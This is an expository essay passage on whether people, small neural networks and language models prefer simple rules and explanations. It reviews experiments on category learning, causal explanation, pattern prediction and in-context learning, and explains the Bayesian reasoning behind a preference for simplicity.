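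Suppose there are four features and the options at each choice are equally likely. A condition then takes four bits: one to add it, two to pick a feature and one to pick its value. Each alternative takes two more bits, one to open it and one to close it, and ending the rule takes one.

| Rule | Alternatives | Conditions | End | Total | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit | 7 bits | 1 in 128 |
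| Features 1 and 3 are 0, or features 2 and 4 are 0 | 4 bits | 16 bits | 1 bit | 21 bits | 1 in 2,097,152 |

The short rule starts out 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as probable as the long one. A longer rule is less probable because more choices have to come out right to produce it, so nobody had to add a preference for short rules.

Even odds are arbitrary, so Goodman and colleagues average over every possible setting of the odds. The prior is then about 1 in 288 for the short rule and 1 in 17 million for the long rule, a ratio of about 59,000. (The paper prints half the correct prior for the short rule, but the factors it gives multiply to 1/288.) Averaging also favours rules that reuse a feature. The long rule's prior would be 2.7 times as high if it mentioned feature 1 in both alternatives and never mentioned feature 2.

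Data can overcome this prior. In a set of nine labelled examples from a 1978 experiment by Medin and Schaffer, the short rule gets seven right and the long rule gets all nine. The model allows for mistaken labels, so each error divides a rule's probability by eᵇ instead of eliminating the rule. Showing the same examples several times multiplies b by the number of showings. With b = 1 for a single showing, the short rule's two errors divide its probability by e², or 7.4, and it remains about 8,000 times as probable as the long rule. After five showings the divisor is 22,000, and the short rule is still more probable. After six it is 163,000, and the long rule becomes 2.8 times as probable as the short one.

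People also move from simple rules to more accurate ones as they practise. In an experiment by McKinley and Nosofsky, two features each predicted the category imperfectly, while the relation between two others predicted it perfectly. People relied mainly on the single features at first and on the relation later. The grammar model accounted for 69% of the variation in their judgements after one round of training and 95% at the end, though with a different value of b fitted to each stage.

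The model also predicts the right order of difficulty for the six types, with error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%. It predicts more errors on type III than on type II, even though their shortest formulas are equally long. One reason may be that it favours rules that reuse features, since type II involves two features and type III involves all three. The model also gives weight to simple rules that are only partly right, and the types differ in how useful such rules are. A learner that considers many rules at once can therefore find one category harder than another even when their shortest rules are the same length.

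### Finding the basic operations

The grammar builds rules from "and", "or" and "not", but other sets of basic operations can express the same rules. A single operation, NAND, which is true unless both of its inputs are true, is enough to build every logical rule. As in the grue example, which rules are short depends on what we treat as basic. For example, "red or square, but not both" is long when written with "and", "or" and "not", but takes a single step if "one or the other but not both" is a basic operation. With that operation, even parity on three features, the hardest of the six types, would need only three mentions of features.

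In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) use the rules people find easy as evidence about what their mental language contains. This inference relies on people preferring rules that are short in that language. They recruited 1,596 people online to learn an alien word, "wudsy", which had one of 108 meanings. Some meanings were logical combinations such as "circle and blue". Others depended on the other objects in the set, such as "there is another object with the same shape".

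On each turn, people saw between one and five shapes of different colours and sizes and guessed which were wudsy. They then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen for the rest of the task. Each person saw 25 sets, about 75 objects in all, so the researchers could follow how people's guesses changed after each set. Unlike Feldman's amoebas, these objects often fit several rules, and people's guesses showed which rules they favoured.

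The test then compares many possible languages. For each one, a learning model that allows for forgetting predicts what people would guess at every step if they preferred rules that are short in that language. A second model infers from people's guesses how readily they use each operation.

In a language with NAND as its only operation, "not both circular and blue" takes one step and "circular and blue" takes three, but people were more accurate on "circular and blue". Random guessing would do equally well on both, since one is the opposite of the other. Feldman's labelling effect could also produce the difference, so the case against NAND has to rest on the whole pattern of people's guesses.

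The set of operations that best fitted people's guesses was larger than the minimum needed to express every rule. It allowed statements about whether some or all objects have a property ("first-order" quantification), but not statements that generalise over properties or sets themselves ("second-order" quantification).

This partly answers the worry that any prior is a simplicity prior in some language. Piantadosi and colleagues chose the language to fit the data, but one language had to fit people's guesses about 108 meanings, so they couldn't call each rule short just because people found it easy. They picked the meanings by hand, though, and warn that these may not be typical of human concepts. They also don't think most everyday concepts are logical rules.

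### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured how much evidence people need to give up a simple explanation. Students read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, while two other diseases cause one each. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

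That could be sound reasoning about probability. If the three diseases are equally common and fairly rare, having one is more likely than having two. So in a second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the 750 aliens on the planet have each disease. In one version, 50 have the disease that causes both symptoms, while the other two diseases affect 268 and 280 aliens. If those two diseases are independent, about 100 aliens have both, so the pair is twice as likely as the single disease.

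There were eight versions of the numbers, with 18 students for each. As the pair became more likely, fewer students chose the single disease, but 71% chose it overall. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third did. Lombrozo estimated that the students as a group used the numbers about as much as they should have, but behaved as if they had started with odds of about four to one in favour of the single disease. (The 95% confidence interval was 2.3 to 6.)

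| Odds from the numbers, single disease to pair | Share choosing the single disease without a bias | With a four-to-one bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 29% |

The table is based on the assumption that the share of students choosing an explanation matches its probability. On that assumption, the pair has to be four times as likely as the single cause before half of the students choose it, which is equivalent to a two-bit penalty for the second cause in a simplicity prior.

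Most of the students could have worked out the probabilities, since 69% solved a similar mathematics problem, but those who solved it were hardly more likely to choose the pair. About half of the students justified their choice as more probable, including some who had chosen the less probable option. Many therefore seem to have judged probability by simplicity instead of calculating it.

The preference disappears when the answer is obvious. In an earlier study by Lagnado, computer science students who were told the probability of having both diseases answered according to it, and Lombrozo's last experiment also found that unambiguous information overcomes the preference. This is consistent with people having a simplicity prior, since strong evidence should override one. But it suggests that the four-to-one figure depends on how hard the probabilities are to see, rather than being a fixed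 property of the mind.

The figure also depends on what counts as a cause. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, compared counting every cause in an explanation with counting only the unexplained ones. Suppose a patient is tired and has lost weight. Insomnia and poor appetite would explain this with two causes, both unexplained. Adding depression, which would explain the insomnia and the poor appetite, makes three causes but leaves only one unexplained. People preferred the account with depression, so they seem to minimise the number of unexplained causes rather than the total.

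The preference reverses for some problems. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for one cause over two when people had to explain two independent effects, and a modest preference when either explanation was sufficient for a single effect. With a third causal structure, people favoured the more complex explanation. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) suggest a possible reason in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*. Simple explanations generally have a higher prior probability, but complex ones often account better for the data, so a learner who cares about both should sometimes prefer the complex explanation.

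### Remembering and predicting patterns

Memory provides another test, because a pattern with a short description leaves less to store. Chater and Vitányi cite work by Garner showing that the more structure people find in something, the more easily they remember it, and work by Falk and Konold showing that the more structure people find, the less random it looks to them. Both results fit the compression account, but finding structure also makes a stimulus easier to process, so they can't show that description length causes these effects.

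For a more specific test, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues wrote a small programming language for drawing geometric shapes, with instructions to repeat a step, join steps together or place one drawing inside another. The length of the shortest program for a shape predicted how well people remembered it and how complex they thought it was. Program lengths in a language without those instructions predicted both less well. As with logical rules, how well length predicts what people find simple depends on the language used to measure it.

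Mills, Tenenbaum and Cheyette (2023), in *Human spatiotemporal pattern learning as probabilistic program synthesis*, extended this kind of language to prediction. They asked 50 adults to guess where a dot would move next on paths such as spirals, zigzags and staircases. Each person saw 20 of the 50 paths and made 20 predictions on each, with the earlier points visible on the screen. On average, 12 of the 20 first guesses were close enough to count as correct. The typical error fell from 94% of the length of the dot's next step at the start of a path to 21% at the end. People made larger errors on the paths they rated as more complicated.

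Mills and colleagues compared these guesses with several models of learning. One fitted a straight-line trend to the dot's position, another used a single type of smooth or repeating curve, and a third could combine such curves. The last used short programs built from instructions such as "move", "turn", "speed up" and "repeat". The two models that could combine simple parts into larger structures did best, and the one that used programs matched people's successes and mistakes most closely.

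Unlike Feldman's task, this one tests generalisation directly, because several continuations were possible at every step. The results are good evidence that people's hypotheses resemble short programs, but weaker evidence for a simplicity prior, because the models differ in which patterns they can represent as well as in how they penalise complexity. A fairer test of simplicity would keep the program language the same and change only the prior.

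### Do people use rules at all?

According to exemplar theories, people store the examples they have seen and classify a new object by its similarity to them, without forming a rule. These theories explain why some members of a category seem more typical than others, which would be puzzling if a definition determined what belongs to the category.

Exemplar models also fit some of the data very well. After training on Medin and Schaffer's nine examples, people judged those nine and seven new ones. An exemplar model accounted for 96% of the variation in their judgements and the grammar model for 98%. The grammar model needed only one adjustable number while the exemplar model needed at least four, but the difference in fit is too small to show that people use rules. ALCOVE, an exemplar model that learns which features to attend to, predicts that type II becomes harder than types III, IV and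 V if its attention learning is switched off.

The grammar model can explain typicality too. The examples usually leave several rules possible, and an object that satisfies all of them will seem more typical than one that satisfies only some. Goodman and colleagues suggest that each person holds one or a few of these rules. Piantadosi and colleagues saw signs of this in individual learning curves. Many people made mistakes up to a certain point and almost none afterwards, as if they had suddenly found the rule, while average accuracy across everyone rose smoothly.

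Exemplar theories have more trouble with abstract patterns. In *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2017) showed 120 people three unfamiliar objects that followed a pattern, such as having the same part at both ends and a different one in the middle. People then decided which of 24 further objects belonged with them. A new object made of different parts can follow this pattern and still look quite unlike the examples. A model that infers short programs predicted people's answers significantly better than two exemplar models, one that compared lists of parts and one that compared images using features from a neural network.

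The experiment also bears on how to measure a program's length. A program for "same at both ends" has to store the first part under a name and recall it later. The results suggest that people do this automatically, so it adds nothing to a rule's complexity. If so, counting every step of the program would overstate how complex people find such rules.

I think exemplar theories are a serious alternative for small sets of familiar features, where similarity and short rules make nearly the same predictions, but a poor one for patterns that carry over to new parts. People could also use both similarity and rules on the same task.

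### Description length or effort?

A different objection is that when people choose simpler hypotheses, as they often do, simplicity is not the reason. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that people prefer what is easy for them to process, which often has little to do with formal simplicity. The title refers to Ptolemy's astronomy, which described the planets' paths with circles moving on circles. This system is famously complicated, but astronomers who calculated with ruler and compass found it efficient.

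In Lombrozo's experiment, for example, a single disease explains both symptoms, so people have less to hold in mind. If they judge explanations that are easier to hold in mind to be more likely, they will choose the single disease even if they have no preference for fewer causes. This can't fully explain their choices, which also followed the numbers they were given, but it would explain the four-to-one bias as well as a simplicity prior does. Giving people something else to remember while they choose might distinguish the two accounts, because the effort account predicts a stronger bias when people are already using their memory for something else.

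Endress makes the same argument about an experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, in which people decided whether an animal was a "velmo" or a "zorgit" from the number of spots on its back. There were three possible spot counts for velmos and one, four or a hundred for zorgits, depending on the version of the experiment. People classified the animal as a zorgit less often when zorgits had more possible spot counts. Endress suggests that a hundred possibilities are hard to picture.

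The effort account seems unnecessary here. If all the numbers are equally likely, a zorgit with a hundred possible numbers has any particular one only 1% of the time, compared with 33% for a velmo. People who thought the two animals equally common beforehand should therefore favour the velmo by 33 to 1. This preference follows from the Bayesian evidence, which penalises flexible models, and it doesn't require a simplicity prior either.

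Endress's strongest evidence is that the same pattern can be easy to learn in one setting and hard in another. Adults readily learn that a sound repeats when vowels carry the pattern, but fail when consonants carry it. They can learn a repetition pattern over kinds of meaning, such as animals and clothes, but not over nouns and verbs. Many animals quickly learn to associate a taste with sickness but have great difficulty associating it with pain. In each pair the computation is the same, so its formal complexity can't explain the difference. Sometimes a pattern with a longer formal description is even easier to notice. People see that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they see that it consists of two identical shapes side by side, although mirroring a shape takes one more operation than copying it.

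Endress also criticises Chater and Vitányi's statement that the choice of programming language matters only up to an added constant. As with grue, the choice of language can determine which rules count as simple. A program that multiplies is longer than one that adds if the language has only addition built in, but the two can be equally long if it has both.

Researchers who believe in a language of thought can accept much of this. Piantadosi and colleagues also hold that simplicity depends on the basic operations, and they run experiments to find out what those are. A language of thought can easily accommodate symmetry if mirroring is one of its basic operations. Endress still wants a measure of complexity, but one based on the operations that real learners have.

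The differences between vowels and consonants, or between tastes and sounds, are harder to fit into the theory. We could add special operations for each, but every addition makes the theory less able to predict what people will find easy in untested settings. Endress suggests that these differences may reflect what was useful in the learner's environment. For instance, sickness usually comes from something eaten, and pain from something outside the body. A general preference for short descriptions would not produce the difference between tastes and sounds unless the learner's language already contained it.

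## Do people and small neural networks show the same preference for simplicity?

People and networks both favour simple rules in separate studies, but the tasks are usually too different to compare. A few studies have given both the same task. When they learn to sort objects into categories, small networks and people start with the same kind of simple rule and move on from it in similar ways. When they choose between two explanations, people favour the less flexible one even if told to ignore flexibility, while networks favour it only if their training rewards it.

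### Learning to sort eight bees

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, asked 87 people to sort drawings of eight bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, with two possible values for each. People went through the full set 48 times, in random order, and saw the right answer after each choice. A rule based on one feature, such as "short wings are good", did better than chance but got some bees wrong.

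The researchers trained a network on the same categories, starting from small weights, and averaged its results over 1,000 runs. The network had one hidden layer (between input and output) of 20 units. An earlier study by Carcassi and Szymanik also found a human-like simplicity bias in networks trained on logical categories, according to *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024).

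One possible category is the majority rule, under which a bee is good if at least two of its three features have the "good" value. Each feature alone sorts six of the eight bees correctly. All three one-feature rules are right about the bee with three good values and the bee with none, but for each of the other six bees, one rule is wrong. Across the different categories, both people and networks were faster to learn the bees that every useful one-feature rule sorts correctly than to learn the rest.

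That fits a preference for one-feature rules, but it also fits the exemplar theories in the last section. Under the majority rule, the bee with three good values differs by one feature from three other good bees, while a bee with two good values differs by one feature from one good bee and two bad ones. A learner that judges by similarity would therefore also find the first bee easier to classify.

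### Inferring a person's current rule

For a more general measure, Rubruck and colleagues calculated the sensitivity of the rule each learner was using at each stage. This is easy for a network, because you can present all eight bees at any moment and read off its answers. With a person, you have to infer the rule from one choice at a time, and a single pass through the bees isn't enough to tell guessing from a complicated rule. Over several passes, however, only someone who is guessing keeps changing their answer for the same bee.

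A hidden Markov model uses this difference. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few hidden states, each defined by eight probabilities of answering "good", one for each bee. In a state of pure guessing, all eight are 0.5. In the state "short wings are good", the probabilities are close to 1 for the four short-winged bees and close to 0 for the other four. On each trial, the person either stays in the same state or switches to another.

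The fitting procedure starts with rough lists and estimates which state the person was probably in on each trial. It then revises the lists to match those estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Adding states always improves the fit, so the researchers chose the number of states with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The penalty depends on how many rules a person used, not on how complicated each rule was, so it shouldn't make people's rules look simpler than they are.

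Sensitivity rose during learning in both people and networks. It goes from 1 to 1.5, for instance, when somebody moves from a one-feature rule to the majority rule. The networks' sensitivity was bound to rise somewhat, because a network with small starting weights gives nearly the same answer to every bee, and a constant answer has a sensitivity of zero. A learner that memorised the good bees one at a time could also show a rise. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people and networks follow the same learning path.

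### Twenty people and the hidden feature

After training, people judged bees with one feature hidden and got no feedback. Rubruck and colleagues analysed the answers of 20 people who were right more than 87.5% of the time by the end of training. All 20 had learned a category, such as the majority rule, where any of the three features could have served as a first rule.

This tests inductive bias directly. If the two visible features of a bee disagree, the majority depends on the hidden one, so even someone who knows the rule perfectly cannot determine the answer. For each person and feature, the researchers compared the person's accuracy during learning on the bees that the feature sorts correctly with how often the person's later choices agreed with that feature when it was visible. People who had relied more on a feature while learning also relied more on it when they had to generalise.

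The result covers only people, since the researchers did not report testing the networks on incomplete bees. It also does not show that the early rule caused the later choices, because someone who notices wings more readily than legs would rely on wings both times.

### One network for each person

In a follow-up, *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared people and networks much more closely. They taught 207 people to sort eight insects, and trained a separate network on each person's exact sequence of 240 trials. Six of the insects followed a one-feature rule and two were exceptions, which is type V in Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's list.

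Scores on the exceptions are a better test than rising sensitivity. A learner that guesses should get half the exceptions right, while one that applies the simple rule to them will get them wrong. When exceptions appeared at a constant rate, people scored 44% on them in the first block of 48 trials, significantly below chance. The average score of the 63 matching networks also fell to 44% around the 70th trial. Both people and networks had evidently applied the simple rule to insects it didn't fit.

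The researchers also changed the order of training while keeping the total number of exceptions the same. They then identified the strategy that best described each learner's answers. In the table, "full rule" means the simple rule with both exceptions.

| Exceptions during training | People, full rule | Networks, full rule | People, simple rule only | Networks, simple rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
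| Increasingly common | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Constant rate | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Increasingly rare | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

People and networks both did best when they learned the simple rule first and met the exceptions gradually. Part of this resemblance comes from how the networks were set up. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and internal noise and kept the one that best matched people's average learning curves. They also assumed that networks, like inattentive people, answer at random on 30% of trials. But the gradual order helped networks with the exceptions in 34 of the 35 combinations, so this effect doesn't depend on the tuning.

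They then compared the share of people using each strategy with the share of networks using it. The average gap was 9.1 percentage points when both had trained in the same order, and about 12.0 when the researchers shuffled the networks between orders. None of 5,000 shuffles gave a gap as small as 9.1. Still, the shuffled networks resembled people almost as well, so much of the match must come from features of learning that don't depend on training order.

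The gradual order made people more accurate on both ordinary insects and exceptions, but it made networks slightly less accurate on the ordinary ones. This drop disappeared after one more block with the usual mixture of insects, which suggests that the networks had been giving too much weight to the most recent examples.

### Changing the bias with experience

In a second experiment, 1,027 other people and their matching networks first learned to sort a different set of insects. The category depended on one feature for some, and for others on whether exactly one of two features was present, so they had to attend to both. All of them then learned the rule with exceptions.

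| First task | People with full rule by the last block, constant rate | People with full rule by the last block, gradual order |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 41.7% | 78.8% |
| Two features | 51.4% | 73.4% |

In people, the gradual order helped more after the one-feature task than after the two-feature task. The same was true of networks, whose accuracy on exceptions rose by 5.1 percentage points with the gradual order after the one-feature task and by 1.8 after the two-feature task. So in both people and networks, the preference for simple rules depends partly on what they have learned before.

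In the networks, the reason can be seen in the hidden layer. After the one-feature task, its responses to the eight insects varied along little more than one dimension, so the network had almost stopped representing the features it would need for the exceptions. When the researchers froze the hidden layer at its starting weights and trained only the output, the first task no longer affected how much a gradual order helped.

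The evidence for people is indirect, because nobody measured how the participants' brains represented the insects. Some participants slowed down mainly when the relevant feature changed from one trial to the next, which suggests that they were ignoring the other two features. These participants gained more from the gradual order. This pattern fits the networks' mechanism.

### Which shape produced the dots?

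*How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how people choose between explanations that differ in flexibility. On each trial, people saw two shapes and a cloud of ten dots, and decided which shape had produced the dots. The instructions described the shapes as flower beds and the dots as seeds from one flower. A computer had picked one shape at random, then a random point on that shape, and scattered the dots around that point.

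The best answer depends on more than distance. Suppose one shape is a point, the other is a line one unit long whose nearest end is one unit from the point, and the centre of the dots is midway between them. The dots are equally probable whether the flower was at the point or at the nearest place on the line. But the flower could have been anywhere on the line, and the dots are less probable if it was farther along. Averaged along the line, the probability of the dots is about 70% of their probability if the flower was at the point, so the odds favour the point by 1.4 to 1.

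This average is the Bayesian evidence for a shape. With enough data, its logarithm is approximately

best fit − dimensionality − boundary − volume − robustness.

Each of the last four terms penalises one kind of flexibility, and each was tested with a different pair of shapes. The last column of the table gives the ideal odds when the centre of the dots is midway.

| Penalty | What raises it | Favoured shape | Other shape | Ideal odds |
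|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | More adjustable parameters | Point | Line | 1.4 to 1 |
| Boundary | A best fit at the very end of the shape | Line lying across the dots' path | Line pointing at the dots | 4.5 to 1 |
| Volume | More distinguishable possibilities | Line of one unit | Line of three units | 2.7 to 1 |
| Robustness | A fit that worsens quickly away from the best point | Curve bending around the dots | Curve bending away from them | 1.6 to 1 |

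For d parameters and N dots, the dimensionality penalty is (d/2) ln(N/2π). A point has no parameters and a line has one, the position along it, so with ten dots this penalty alone changes the odds by a factor of 1.26. The volume penalty is the logarithm of the line's length, measured in units of the dots' scatter, so tripling the length changes the odds by a factor of three. (The table's figures differ a little from these because the ends of the lines also matter.)

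The other two penalties depend on where the dots are. If a line is aimed at the dots, the best point on it is the near end, and every other point is farther away. A line lying crosswise to the dots has good points on both sides of its best one. Similarly, a curve that bends around the dots keeps much of its length close to them.

Piasini and colleagues tested 202 people in four groups of about 50, one group for each pair of shapes. Everyone did 500 trials and saw a score only after each hundred. An ideal player who took the penalties into account would have got only about five more answers right, so people had little chance to learn the penalties.

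The researchers estimated how strongly each person's choices followed distance and how strongly they followed the penalty, then divided the second estimate by the first. They call this ratio relative sensitivity, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a yes-or-no function. It is 0 for someone who always picks the nearer shape and 1 for an ideal Bayesian. People averaged 4.66 for dimensionality, 1.12 for boundary, 0.23 for volume and 2.21 for robustness.

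People therefore responded to all four penalties, but by very different amounts. At 0.23, a line three times as long has only a 1.3-fold disadvantage instead of a threefold one. At 4.66, the dimensionality penalty changes the odds by a factor of about 3 instead of 1.26. Individuals also varied widely, and those further from the ideal value tended to make more mistakes, especially in the dimensionality and robustness groups.

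### When only distance matters

The preference might have come from the instructions, which encouraged people to think about where a flower could have been. Piasini and colleagues therefore told a second group of 201 people to report which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. Flexibility is irrelevant to this question, so an ideal player's sensitivity to every penalty is 0.

They also trained 50 networks on each version of the task. These networks were larger than the ones that learned about insects. The networks received the shapes as pictures, processed by an existing image-recognition network called VGG16, and the dots as coordinates. Each version had 250,000 training examples, labelled with the right answers for that version.

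| Penalty | People, find the source | People, find the nearest | Networks, find the source | Networks, find the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 | 2.29 | About 1 | About 0 |
| Boundary | 1.12 | 0.89 | About 1 | About 0 |
| Volume | 0.23 | 0.19 | About 1 | About 0 |
| Robustness | 2.21 | 2.27 | About 1 | About 0 |

People still preferred simplicity when this could only reduce their accuracy. The new instructions may have weakened this preference in the case of dimensionality, where the average fell by half, but changed it little for the other penalties. The networks used the penalties only when they helped.

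Piasini and colleagues suggest that people weren't sure which point on each shape was nearest and so averaged over the possibilities, which applies the penalties automatically. In support of this, simulated observers that averaged along the shapes favoured the simpler shape in all four pairs. Blurring an observer's view of the dots had inconsistent effects, and making its choices more erratic had no effect.

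A learner may bring a preference for simplicity to a task or learn it from the task. In the first version of the task, the right answers already reflect the penalties, so a network that learns to answer well will use them whatever its own inductive bias is. Its preference for simpler shapes comes from the training examples, and training on different examples removes it. People's preference didn't come from the experiment's answers, so they must have had it beforehand. They may have learned it earlier in life, as the people who sorted insects carried over habits from their first task.

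The comparison is also uneven because each network trained on 250,000 examples with answers, while people had a short practice session and a score after every hundred trials. With as much practice, people might learn to ignore flexibility too. The networks' training examples also included ambiguous dots with the right answers, so an inductive bias had little chance to affect what they learned. A fairer test would train the networks only on dots that are clearly nearer to the correct shape, so that both versions of the task give the same answers, and then test them on ambiguous dots.

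### Doubts about the shapes

The reviews published with *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* are favourable but raise three doubts. One reviewer notes that the study used only four pairs of shapes, so the results might be specific to them. Piasini and colleagues reply that the boundary and robustness penalties change with the position of the dots, so each pair covers a range of values. They agree that dimensionality and volume took only two values each, and leave testing a wider range of shapes to later work.

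The same reviewer wasn't sure that sensitivity to a penalty means that people prefer simpler shapes. According to the reply, "preference" makes sense here only when both shapes are equally far from the dots, and in that case the raw choices show a preference for the simpler shape without any modelling. People switch from one shape to the other at a point closer to the more complex shape.

Another reviewer doubted that people could calculate such penalties on the fly, and wondered whether they use rules of thumb instead. The paper suggests that people give more weight to penalties that are easy to work out, which would explain why dimensionality scores highest and volume lowest. But the reply weakens this explanation for volume's low score by conceding that volume may not be hard to work out in this task, since it depends only on the length of a line.

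*How Occam's razor guides human and machine inference*, an earlier poster (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2022), mentions one such rule of thumb. When one of the shapes is a point, people may count it as an eleventh dot, which would pull the apparent centre of the cloud an eleventh of the way towards the point. By a rough calculation, somebody who did this and otherwise chose the nearer shape would score about 2 on dimensionality, close to the 2.29 of the people who looked for the nearest shape. The dimensionality score, the highest of the four, is therefore the least secure. The rule of thumb can't explain the scores for boundary and robustness, because neither of those pairs includes a point.

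### Simple rules and inflexible explanations

The insect and bee tasks test whether learners favour simple functions from features to category, while the dots task tests whether they favour simple explanations among those shown on the screen. A network that ignores the penalties in the dots task and picks the nearest shape is computing a function that is, if anything, simpler than averaging along both shapes. A network could therefore have a strong bias towards simple functions and still show no preference for inflexible explanations, so the difference between people and networks in the dots task doesn't contradict their similarity in the insect task.

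The insect task gives better evidence of a shared bias, because both people and networks applied the simple rule to the exceptions even though the training answers contradicted it. But they may share only a tendency to find the most useful single feature first. The networks received each feature as a separate number, which made one-feature rules easy to express from the start. A network that had to find wings and legs in a photograph might begin with a different rule.

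A harder test would use categories that rank differently under different measures of simplicity. For example, people usually find it easier to learn whether two features match (type II) than to learn the majority rule (type IV), even though the matching rule has higher sensitivity. If small networks favour low sensitivity, they should learn the majority rule more easily, and their preference would differ from people's even with only eight objects to sort.

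## Do language models choose the simplest rule that fits their examples?

The networks that sorted insects learned by changing their weights over hundreds of trials. A language model can also learn a rule from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Given examples that fitted both a one-bit rule and a three-bit rule, GPT-4 followed the one-bit rule. On more complicated problems, though, language models often give explanations that work but are longer than necessary. Their preference for simple rules seems to come mostly from their training data, which need not be human text.

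### Compression one symbol at a time

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this task rewards compression. The argument uses prequential coding, a way to send data without writing down the rule behind the data.

The sender and the receiver run identical copies of a learner, which gives every possible next symbol a probability. If the symbol that comes up had probability p, the sender spends −log₂ p bits on it. Both copies then learn from that symbol before predicting the next one. The whole message takes

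Σ −log₂ p(next symbol | all earlier symbols)

bits. Training a language model reduces exactly this sum.

Suppose the message is ABABABAB. One learner ignores context and counts how often each letter has appeared. A second keeps separate counts for what follows A and what follows B, and a third keeps separate counts for what follows each run of three letters. All three start every count at one, so after B has followed A twice, the second learner gives B a probability of 3/4 after the next A. The table shows how many bits each learner needs for each letter.

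| Learner looks at | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier letters | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 9.3 |
| The last letter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 5.3 |
| The last three letters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 6.6 |

The learner without context keeps making errors. As and Bs are equally common, so it needs about one bit per letter however long the message is. The other two learners can both express the alternating rule, which makes no errors, so they need bits only because they have to learn it. The learner that looks back three letters needs 1.3 bits more than the one that looks back one letter, because its counts take longer to become useful. The difference would be larger for a less regular message, since there are eight possible runs of three letters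 to learn about and only two single letters. The total number of bits therefore reflects both errors and complexity, as it does in the two-part code, but nobody has to work out the length of a rule.

When a language model learns a rule from a prompt, its weights act as the learner, and the rule exists only in the numbers the model computes while reading that prompt. Training favours weights that find rules quickly, and a simple rule is one that takes few examples to find.

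The code leaves out the length of the learner itself. A learner with ABABABAB already stored in it could send that message in almost no bits. Elmoznino and colleagues deal with this by requiring one learner to compress many different datasets, so that memorising any one of them helps little. But the learner can still store rules that come up often. If one training sequence in eight consisted of the digits of pi, a well-trained model could encode those digits in about three bits, however many there were. Which rules are simple for such a model therefore depends on what was common in its training.

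Elmoznino and colleagues tested the theory on small problems, such as fitting lines and sums of sine waves, and breaking codes in the game Mastermind. Models trained to predict each item from the earlier ones generalised far better than models trained only to fit the examples they had. However, current methods produced some learners that underfitted their data or failed on unfamiliar kinds of task.

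### Short and long memories

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols. In an order-1 chain only the last symbol matters, and in an order-3 chain the last three do. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference, so no sequence can rule out order 3.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained small transformers on 300-symbol sequences, half from order-1 chains and half from order-3 chains. Each sequence had new, randomly drawn probabilities, so the transformers had to work them out from the sequence itself. On new order-1 sequences, their predictions matched a count of which symbol follows which. On new order-3 sequences, they matched a count based on the last three symbols. The transformers therefore used the longer memory only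 when the sequence required it.

Bayesian evidence explains why. For a long sequence,

log evidence ≈ log of best fit − ½ × Vˢ(V − 1) × log T,

where V is the number of different symbols, s is the order and T is the length of the sequence. The term Vˢ(V − 1) counts the probabilities that a chain of order s can adjust, so this is the same kind of penalty as the one for dimensionality in the dots task.

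With an alphabet of two symbols, an order-1 chain has two adjustable probabilities and an order-3 chain has eight. For a sequence of 300 symbols, the penalty for the six extra probabilities is about 25 bits. If the sequence is order 1, they improve the fit by very little, and order 1 is easily the better choice. If instead looking back three symbols saves 0.2 bits per symbol, the saving after 50 symbols is 10 bits and the penalty is 17, so order 1 is still better. After 300 symbols the saving is 60 bits, and order 3 is better. The saving grows in proportion to the length of the sequence while the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so if the sequence does have a longer memory, enough data will always make it detectable.

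In another test, the transformer had to predict a number from ten inputs. In half of the training problems, only the first five inputs mattered. With five to nine examples, a formula that uses five inputs and one that uses all ten can both fit perfectly, but they usually give different answers for the next case. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the five-input formula when that formula was the true one.

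### What the training mixture contributes

When Deora and colleagues gave order-1 sequences to a transformer trained only on order-3 chains, it still used the last three symbols. Similarly, the regression model kept using all ten inputs on simpler problems if it had trained only on problems where all ten mattered. The preference for the simpler rule therefore depends on the training data. It appears when the data include both simple and complex problems, because a good predictor then has to tell them apart.

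The transformer also chose only between the two kinds of rule in its training data, rather than finding the simplest rule in general. After training on orders 1 and 3, it treated order-4 sequences as order 3, and it didn't settle clearly on any one way of counting for order-2 sequences.

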